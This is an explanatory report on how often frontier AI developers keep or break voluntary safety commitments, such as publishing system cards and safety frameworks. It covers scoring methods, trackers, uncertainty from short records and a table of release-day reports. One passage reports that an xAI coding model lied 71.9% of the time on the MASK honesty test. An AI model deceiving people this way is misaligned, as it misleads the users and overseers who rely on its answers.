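# Which AI safety commitments developers keep and which they break

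## What developers have promised and what counts as keeping a promise

An AI safety commitment is a developer's public promise to do, or not do, something specific for the sake of safety. The most important ones come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models or ones close to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 these companies have promised governments and the public that they will publish safety reports, let outsiders test their models, protect those models from theft, and hold back any model that proves too dangerous. Most of these promises are not legally enforceable, so a company that breaks one usually faces little more than criticism.

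Measuring how reliably developers keep their promises requires counting the kept ones as well as the broken ones, just as estimating the risk of flying requires counting safe flights as well as crashes. The unit of the count is the occasion, an event, such as the release of a new model, on which a commitment called for action. The denominator is all the occasions on which a commitment applied, whether or not the developer kept it. The result depends heavily on the exact wording of the commitments.

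### The instruments

The first set of promises dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have internal and external "red teams" attack their models to find faults, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-made audio and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. The last two commitments, on research into societal risks and on using AI against problems such as cancer, are much less specific.

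Eight more companies joined the White House commitments in September 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the signatories and that voluntary measures carry no penalties. The companies said they intended the promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The promises remained in place after the government rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

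Between the two rounds, the White House changed which models the model-specific promises cover. In July 2023 they applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. In the September version, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), they apply to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model. If a developer releases its best model so far but a rival's is stronger, only the September version covers the release. Two people could therefore honestly count the same company's releases and disagree about how many the promises cover, depending on which version they used.

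The next pledges came with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Companies published their safety policies in the week before it. In the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce, called this a first step towards assurance. At the summit, four major developers agreed to external pre-deployment testing, in which people outside the company examine a model before its release. That pledge had no legal force either. Computer Weekly later asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the latest voluntary agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

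Those agreements were the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included companies from outside the United States, such as Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, contains two promises that matter for the rest of this report. First, each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's own document on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Second, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the company's own thresholds. The companies could let their approaches "evolve", provided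 they told the public about the changes and gave reasons.

Some developers had begun writing frameworks before Seoul, the first in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Nine include conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. All twelve include provisions for revision, and a framework taken alone is a company policy that the company can rewrite.

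### What has become law

Parts of this voluntary structure now have legal force. In Europe, the AI Act places binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet them. Signing is optional, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta declined. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, as METR quotes it, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

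California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, whereas before it only broke a promise. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the law firm commentary site Mondaq.

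People disagree about how much the state laws change. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to these policies, argues that the laws leave both the content of the frameworks and the checking to the companies, with a maximum fine in California of $1 million per violation. Her best evidence is that Anthropic, shortly before SB 53 took effect, published a separate and thinner document to satisfy the law, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is more hopeful about the same design, in which companies write the rules and disclose their evidence, and government bodies gain the power to check it. Both descriptions can be right, since the power to check helps only to the extent that California uses it. The state laws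 also may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and it proposed no federal framework requirement in their place.

The newest agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is again voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of models in training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. They acknowledged that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law one day, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry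 Leaders* (2026).

### Seven types of promise

The same promises appear across these documents, often in nearly the same words. At Seoul, the signatories reaffirmed most of the White House list as current best practice. Sorting the promises by subject lets readers compare how well developers have kept each kind.

| Type | What developers undertake | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A safety report (a "system card" or "model card") with each significant new model, and a published safety framework | White House 2023, Seoul, SB 53 |
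| External testing | Red-teaming that draws on independent experts; access for outside testers before release | White House 2023, Bletchley, the 2026 Accord |
| Weight security | Access only for staff who need it, detection of insider threats, secure storage | White House 2023, most safety frameworks |
| Watermarking | A hidden signal or signed provenance data in AI-made audio and images, and a tool to detect it | White House 2023, Seoul |
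| Information sharing and vulnerability reporting | A forum for exchanging risk information with companies and governments; bounties for outsiders who find flaws | White House 2023, Seoul |
| Usage restrictions | Limits on what customers may do with a model, and measures against misuse | Acceptable-use policies, safety frameworks |
| Capability thresholds | Extra safeguards, or a halt, once a model reaches a defined level of dangerous ability | Seoul, safety frameworks, EU Code |

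### Dates, conditions and intentions

Promises of the same type can differ greatly in how firmly they bind. The Accord's signatories met administration officials on 3 December 2026 to set milestones, and the wording reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) varies from one milestone to the next. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, so on 1 January each company will either have kept that promise or not. For the board committee's first review of compliance, the companies "will aim to" hold a meeting by 31 January 2027. This is a statement of intent, despite its date, because a company that tries and fails has still done what it said. Much of the White House list is worded just as loosely. A company that undertakes to "work toward" information sharing, or to "prioritize" research,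 has set no point at which it would have failed. Wang and colleagues found the commitments as a whole too vaguely worded to decide from the text whether a company had fulfilled them.

Some firm promises have no calendar date but recur. The White House signatories promised to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, so that promise falls due with each such release. Dated and recurring promises are both unconditional because they fall due regardless of the model's capabilities.

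A conditional promise takes the form "if the model can do X, we will do Y". OpenAI makes a typical one in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, where it promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer keeps the promise by doing what it said and breaks it otherwise. If the model stays below the threshold, the promise has not come due, and releasing the model doesn't show whether the developer would keep the promise when it became hard to keep. If outsiders can't tell whether the model reached the threshold, they can't tell which of these cases applies.

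That last case is serious because the developer usually runs the tests and interprets the results. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said the policy had created enormous pressure to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

Developers and critics can also disagree about what the condition means. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, as High in cybersecurity. Critics asked why the company had not applied the safeguards against misaligned behaviour (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded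 that the wording was clear. Gallagher observes that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model ships. Unconditional promises are much less open to this kind of dispute.

### Coding an occasion

This report uses six codes for outcomes. An occasion is coded *kept* when the developer did what it had promised by the promised time. For example, Anthropic kept the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, because it had published one well before then. The company wrote its first version before Seoul, so the promise required little further work, but the code is still *kept*.

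*Partly kept* covers promises that developers fulfilled late or incompletely. Gallagher recounts that xAI met the same Seoul deadline with a draft consisting mostly of placeholders and published a fuller version six months later. A stricter coder might call that promise broken, reasoning that placeholders don't count as a framework.

xAI also provides an example of a broken promise. According to Gallagher, its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding. Counting the promise as broken depends on rejecting that argument, and Gallagher, who rejects it, speaks for a campaigning organisation. But an exception that a developer invokes only when a model fails the test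 should not count for much.

A promise is *withdrawn* when the developer weakens or drops it before it binds, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short. It is *unverifiable* when outsiders cannot see enough to judge. Weight security is the standard example. Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence for eleven of the sixteen White House signatories, but the companies had never promised to publish any and have sound security reasons not to, so the missing evidence does not prove a breach. A promise is *untested* when there has been no occasion to keep it yet, as with the Accord's promise to hire an external auditor in early December 2026.

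This report codes a dropped promise as "withdrawn", though critics often treat it as broken. Suppose a developer promises to stop training at some threshold, then deletes the promise while all its models are still below it. The developer hasn't broken the promise, because it never reached the point where it had to stop. Calling the promise kept would be worse, because the developer removed it before it could be tested.

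A developer that rewrites a rule after a model has crossed the rule's threshold has broken its promise, because the old wording applied at the time. Outsiders will sometimes be unable to tell which came first. Withdrawn promises should be counted separately from untested ones, because combining them would hide the pattern that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024, when they argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

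Restraint that a developer never promised should not count as a kept promise. A developer may deserve praise for delaying a model by a month at real expense. But a company that made no promise to delay cannot break one, so counting such delays would add only kept promises to the tally, while releases that went ahead without a delay would not be counted at all. Unpromised delays are evidence of a company's caution, but not of whether it keeps its promises.

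A developer can keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing a set of commitments on what they did for each one, partly so that outsiders can see whether signing made a difference.

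## How kept and broken promises are counted

Calculating how often a promise is kept takes six steps. A researcher has to split the promise into parts that an outsider can check, list the occasions when it applied, gather evidence, code each occasion, settle disagreements between coders, and add up the results. Every step requires judgement, so two careful people can get different rates from the same facts. The most detailed published count is by Wang and colleagues, four researchers who scored all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments. They published a justification for every score, so readers can follow their choices and, in a few places, correct them.

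### From a promise to a score

Because the White House text is too vague to score directly, Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. Weight security, for example, became three indicators: storing the weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. They then wrote a criterion for each indicator. To earn the point for limiting access, a company had to restrict access to the weights themselves. Cohere, which limited access to its cloud infrastructure, and Inflection, which restricted access to data and code, did not earn the point.

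Splitting a promise into separate indicators can change what it requires. The White House signatories promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses in their AI systems, or to add those systems to an existing bug bounty programme. The researchers scored the two options as separate indicators, so a company that kept the promise by doing one of them could score 50%. The average score was 34.4%, but eight of the sixteen companies did at least one of the two things and so kept the promise as worded.

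The next step is to list the occasions when each promise applied. The researchers scored 16 companies once on each of 30 indicators, for 480 scores in total, based on each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3. This makes companies easy to compare, but several of the promises apply more than once, and the scores don't count each occasion. The promise to draw on independent experts for red-teaming covers every major release within scope, but Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a single event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge.

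The researchers used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. They collected the main documents by hand, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find others, and reviewed each one it returned. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis, reasoning that companies should control their own scores through what they disclose. But companies seldom publish evidence of their own breaches. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps regardless of contrary conduct. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though, as the researchers note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

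Another method is to ask the companies, as Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review did in July 2024, a year after the first signing. Six of the seven original signatories replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, and less on information sharing, outside vulnerability reports and public reporting. Wang and colleagues reached broadly similar conclusions from documents.

Two of the four researchers then scored all 480 items independently. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement, which slightly overstates it. About half of the final scores are a yes, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree about half of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement is roughly 0.5 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute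 much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, and they sharpened their criteria as disputes came up. One person's score for a vague promise like "empowering trust and safety teams" therefore deserves little confidence unless someone else has checked it.

### The scores

The last step is to add up the points that companies earned for each commitment. The table gives these totals, counted from the score tables of Wang and colleagues.

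| Commitment | Indicators | Points earned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92.2% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 34 of 64 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34.4% |
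| Weight security | 3 | 8 or 11 of 48 | 17% or 22.9% |

OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13.3%.

The companies earned 256 of 480 points, or 53.3%. In this average, public reporting counts more than three times as much as third-party reporting because it has seven indicators and third-party reporting has two. If each commitment counts equally, the average falls to 49%.

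The averages also mix very different companies. The six highest scorers are the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They average 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten, which include Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir. About 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups come from the scoring itself, because Forum membership earned a company two of the 30 possible points. The overall average of 53% therefore understates how well frontier developers scored.

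Results can vary just as much between indicators within a single commitment. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which the researchers attributed to market incentives, since capabilities help sell a product. The information-sharing commitment scored 53%, although all sixteen companies had joined a suitable forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a standing arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

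### The two figures for weight security

The researchers give two averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the main text. According to the main text, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three, and eleven companies scored zero. The remaining two, Amazon and Google, must have scored one point each. Together the sixteen companies earned 8 of 48 possible points, or 16.7%, which matches the average in the abstract but not the one in the main text.

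The extra three points come from Palantir, which the abstract and main text count among the eleven companies that scored zero. In the score tables, the researchers gave it full marks by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models and so has no such weights to protect. Adding three points to eight gives 11 out of 48, or 22.9%. Palantir's overall score also differs by three points, with 11 out of 30 in the main text and 14 in the tables. Most likely, the researchers changed how they scored Palantir at some stage and updated only some of the figures.

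In the peer-reviewed version, which appeared in October 2025, Wang and colleagues repeat both figures but leave out the company-by-company tables that explain the difference. The overall average is 53% in the longer version's abstract, 54% in the peer-reviewed paper's abstract, and 52% in the abstract on the conference's own page. These discrepancies are small and don't affect the ranking, since weight security comes last on any of the figures. But people often quote such numbers without the tables.

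Leaving Palantir out of the denominator makes the most sense, because it had no model weights to protect. This gives 8 points out of 45, or 17.8%, and corrects the count of companies without adequate public evidence from eleven out of sixteen to ten out of fifteen.

### Silence and promises that do not apply

Two scoring rules affect all of these results, and one of them explains Palantir's case. The first gives a company that has published nothing a zero, the same score as a company that has broken its promise. The second usually counts a promise as kept when it doesn't apply to the company.

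The first rule lowers scores for weight security the most. Of the 45 scores that apply, 8 are a yes and 37 are a no. All 37 were given for missing or insufficient evidence, and none for a documented theft or careless practice. They are "unverifiable", so the low score measures how little companies disclose. The rule also affects red-teaming scores. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for internal red-teaming because its account didn't show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

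Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the rule because the promises were public and high-profile, and because companies could disclose more without weakening their security. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't justify a score of zero. The rule is fair for promises of public reporting, since a company that promised to publish and didn't has broken its promise.

The second rule inflates the score for watermarking. Eight of the sixteen companies had no audio or image models within the scope of the scoring, and each received all four points by default. Amazon's flagship model family produces images but no audio, so Amazon received its audio point by default too. These 33 default points make up more than half of the 59 points behind the headline score of 92.2%. When only the applicable points count, the companies earned 26 of 31, or 83.9%, which is the average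 that the researchers give for the eight companies with such models. Watermarking still has the highest score.

Removing all the default points, including Palantir's three, lowers the overall average only from 53.3% to 49.5%. Comparisons between types of promise are affected more, because silence lowers scores for promises that companies keep in private, while default points raise scores for promises that few companies had occasion to keep. The gap between 92% for watermarking and 17% for weight security therefore exaggerates the difference in how reliably companies keep the two promises, but the scores aren't enough to work out by how much.

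### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, instead grades companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition covers nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F.

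The institute uses broader evidence than Wang and colleagues, including investigative journalism, results on safety benchmarks (standard tests of model behaviour) and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Reviewers can therefore mark a company down when its conduct contradicts its statements. The institute repeats the exercise twice a year with mostly the same indicators, which makes trends visible. OpenAI, for instance, fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions. Such changes may come partly from the method, because the summer edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel.

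The grades do not measure promise-keeping. One indicator covers the Seoul commitments, but others cover things a company may never have promised, such as having a good whistleblowing policy, answering the institute's own survey, or endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company that promised little and kept all of it could still get a poor grade. And Anthropic leads the index even though the institute urges it to reverse its retreat from its pledge to pause.

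Readers also cannot work out a grade for a single type of promise. Watermarking, for example, is one of nine indicators in the domain on current harms. The reviewers weighed the indicators as they saw fit, and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The written evidence for each indicator is more useful here than the grades, but the institute acknowledges that it cannot check companies' claims independently and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

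On weight security, the institute says that companies rarely disclose enough for it to assess their practices, and its index has no indicator for them. Wang and colleagues had similarly little disclosure to work from but still scored weight security, at 17%. Leaving it out is fairer to companies that protect their weights well without disclosing how. It also weakens the incentive to disclose, because the index does not penalize companies that say nothing.

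### Trackers of breaches and changes

The Midas Project, the advocacy group for which Gallagher writes, runs two trackers that follow individual promises more closely. Its Seoul tracker checks whether the companies that signed the commitments at the 2024 summit have kept them. Because the list of signatories is known, the tracker has a denominator and counts companies that published their safety frameworks on time as well as those that didn't. But the promise to publish a framework by the Paris summit fell due only once for each company, so the tracker can show how many companies met that deadline and very little about how reliably any one of them meets deadlines. It also requires judgement about quality, as in the case of xAI's draft, which was full of placeholders.

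The other tracker, Watchtower, records violations of companies' policies and changes to them. That history helps outsiders tell broken promises from withdrawn ones. A count taken at a single date, like that of Wang and colleagues, can miss a promise that a company made and deleted earlier, but someone who compares successive versions of the policy will find it.

Watchtower records violations and policy changes but not releases that went as promised, so it can't be used to calculate how often developers keep their commitments. If one developer has ten entries and another has two, the first may be less reliable, or it may have released many more models or published more detailed policies, which give it more to violate and revise. A company with no safety policy could have no entries. The entries are good evidence about individual cases, but anyone who wants a rate has to find the occasions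 when commitments were kept elsewhere.

### How much a short record can show

Even a complete and accurate count may cover only a few occasions. Suppose a developer promises to publish a safety report with every new model, then releases five models and publishes a report with each. Its observed break rate is zero, but its underlying tendency to break the promise could still be substantial, because it could have kept the promise five times by luck.

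A short calculation gives the size of that uncertainty. If the developer breaks the promise with probability *p* on each occasion, the chance that it keeps the promise *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A common convention is to rule out values of *p* that would make the observed record less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value, called the one-sided 95% upper bound, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For five occasions it is about 45%, so a developer that broke its promise 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of keeping it five times in a row.

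| Occasions, all kept | Break rate that the record still allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 95% |
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 59 | up to 5% |

The upper bound on the break rate falls to 5% only after 59 kept promises with no failures, and few developers have released that many models covered by a single promise. With twenty promises, one failure raises the bound from 14% to 22%.

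A short record is equally weak evidence against a developer. If a company breaks a promise on the only occasion that has arisen, the same reasoning rules out only break rates below 5%. A company that keeps such promises nine times out of ten could have broken this one. Outsiders can still blame it for the breach, but they can't infer from that alone that it usually breaks its promises.

The calculation assumes that the occasions are independent and that the break rate stays the same, but neither is quite true of AI developers. The same few executives decide on every release, so five releases in one year may reflect a single decision to publish reports, and outsiders can then learn less from the record than the table implies. The break rate can also change when a competitor pulls ahead or new managers arrive. And the occasions may have been easy ones. Twenty reports on models that raised no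 serious concerns are weak evidence of what the developer would publish about a model that did.

If a developer released five models and published a report for each, it kept its promise five times out of five, and that count is not in doubt. The uncertainty is about whether it will keep the promise at the sixth release, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether a promise is reliable.

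### Companies or releases

The last choice is whether to count releases or developers. Suppose three developers have each promised to publish a safety report with every model release. The first releases twelve models and publishes twelve reports. The second releases three models and publishes one report. The third releases one model and publishes nothing. Counted by release, they kept the promise 13 times out of 16, or 81%. Averaging the three developers' own rates (100%, 33% and 0%) gives 44%. Only one of the three developers kept the promise every time.

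All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The rate by release measures how often a new model arrives with its report, and the developer with the most releases influences it most. The average by company describes a typical developer, but it gives a company with one release as much weight as a company with twelve, so a single release can change it a lot. The share of companies with a clean record tends to fall over time because every release is another chance to fail, so it tends to favor developers that release few models.

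The rate also depends on what qualifies as a release. Suppose nine of the first developer's twelve models were small variants of the other three. If only major releases count, the industry kept its promise 4 times out of 7, or 57%. The wording of the promise should settle which releases count, but it doesn't always, as the two versions of the White House scope show.

When it is unclear what counts as a release, a developer can improve its record by calling a major model an update. Defining a release before anyone checks which reports are missing largely prevents this. It also stops critics from widening the definition to include every minor variant that came without a report.

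## Publishing safety reports and frameworks on time

The White House signatories promised a public report on each significant new model, and the Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Outsiders can check these promises more easily than most, because they can see whether and when a company has posted a document on its website.

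### What a system card contains

A full system card, which Google, Meta and xAI call a model card, describes what the model can do and how the developer tested it for harmful answers and dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It also covers any outside testing, the safeguards the developer added, and why the developer judged the model fit to release. The White House signatories promised to include their safety evaluations, significant limits on the model's performance, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

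An outsider can tell whether a card is late just by comparing its date with the release date. Developers publicize their releases, and critics usually notice a missing card within days.

The White House text, however, sets no deadline. The signatories promised reports for all significant new public releases, so a card published a month late could meet the literal terms. They also promised that the reports would include the tests of whether the model was fit to deploy, and people need that information when the model is released. The fairest reading is therefore that the card is due on release day and that a developer who publishes it later has partly kept the promise.

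California has since set an explicit deadline. Its *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

### Twenty-one releases

The table covers leading models that the five developers released from February 2025 onwards, along with the releases that drew complaints about missing reports. Each gap starts on the first day that any members of the public, including paying subscribers, could use the model.

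| Developer | Model | Release | Report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deep Research | 2 Feb 2025 | 25 Feb 2025 | 23 days |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 Feb 2025 | None | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 5 Apr 2025 | Same day | 0 |
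| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | None | – |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 16 Apr 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 Jul 2025 | 20 Aug 2025 | 42 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 Aug 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | Same day | 0 |
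| xAI | Grok 4.1 | 17 Nov 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | Same day | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | Same day | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Deep Think update | 12 Feb 2026 | None of its own | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | Same day | 0 |
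| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | Same day | 0 |

Developers published a safety report on the day of release for 15 of the 21 models listed, published one late for three, and published no model-specific report for the other three. The true rate of on-time publication is probably higher, because the list includes the best-known failures but leaves out many routine releases, especially those of smaller models and those from 2026.

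Most of the failures came in the first half of the period. Developers published on time for five of ten releases up to the end of July 2025, and for ten of eleven from August onwards. The EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2025, may have helped, as may public criticism of the earlier gaps. Eleven releases are too few to separate the two effects.

### The developers' defences

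Google defended the delay in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on the Gemini models, told TechCrunch in April 2025 that experimental releases were limited and meant to gather feedback, that Google would publish a card when the model became generally available, and that it had already done safety testing and red-teaming. But within days of the launch, Google had opened the model to everyone who used its Gemini app, including free users. The White House promise covers public releases, with no exception for experimental ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was within scope because it was also Google's most capable model. Google partly kept the promise, since it published the card before general availability, earlier than it had said it would, but about three weeks after the public got the model.

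OpenAI's Deep Research is a similar case. This ChatGPT tool searched the web and wrote long reports using a version of o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI first offered it only to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan, and published the card 23 days later, when it extended access to cheaper plans. According to the card, the safety testing took place before launch, so OpenAI probably delayed only the publication and partly kept this promise too. But during those 23 days, subscribers used the model without knowing that OpenAI had rated it a "medium" risk in every category it tracked, including cybersecurity, where none of its models had reached that level before.

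OpenAI said it would not publish a card for GPT-4.1, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model". A month later, OpenAI published some of the model's safety results on a new web page. The White House promise most likely didn't apply to GPT-4.1, so the model does not belong in the denominator. Even the broader September 2023 version covers only models more powerful than the company's own best, and GPT-4.1 was weaker at reasoning than o1, which OpenAI had released in 2024. OpenAI's past practice is evidence against its explanation, though. Three months before GPT-4.1, it had published a card for o3-mini, a small model, and GPT-4.1 was better at coding than GPT-4.5, which had a card.

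xAI's gaps were the longest, but xAI never signed the White House commitments. At Seoul it promised to be open about how it carried out its safety framework, which is a looser duty than publishing a report with every model. When researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company for releasing Grok 4 without a card, Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published the results six weeks after the release. Its conduct was worse than Google's or OpenAI's, yet it broke no specific promise about reports. A tally of broken promises is therefore kinder to xAI than a ranking of transparency would be.

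### The Gemini 3 Deep Think update

Google's release of an updated Deep Think on 12 February 2026 is the hardest to defend. Deep Think is a mode in which a Gemini model reasons for much longer before answering. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The previous version of Deep Think is a more natural comparison, and the jump from its score of about 45% is still very large. Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

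The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations still applied. When pressed, the spokesperson added that Google had also run extra safety tests, which had cleared the update for release. On 19 February Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Google's launch announcement supports this inference, since it described Gemini 3.1 Pro as the upgraded core intelligence behind the previous week's Deep Think results. If so, the spokesperson's first answer was wrong, and subscribers spent seven days using a frontier model that Google had not announced.

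Google may have kept its promise to evaluate the update, since it says it ran more tests, but nobody outside the company can check this. It broke its promise to publish a report on a significant release. Even if the first answer had been right, Google's past practice counts against it, because the company published a separate card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025. A more generous coder could treat the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro as a report that came a week late.

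### The Paris deadline

Nine of the sixteen companies that signed the commitments at Seoul in May 2024 had published a full safety framework when the Paris summit opened: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had published a draft. The other six were IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu.ai. None of these six was among the twelve companies that METR credited with a framework in December 2025, though the twelve did include Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original sixteen. The count depends on METR's definition of a framework and would be higher if it included general statements of AI principles.

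The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, but Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in early February 2025, just before the Paris summit or as it opened. If these companies had planned to publish anyway, their dates would probably have been more spread out.

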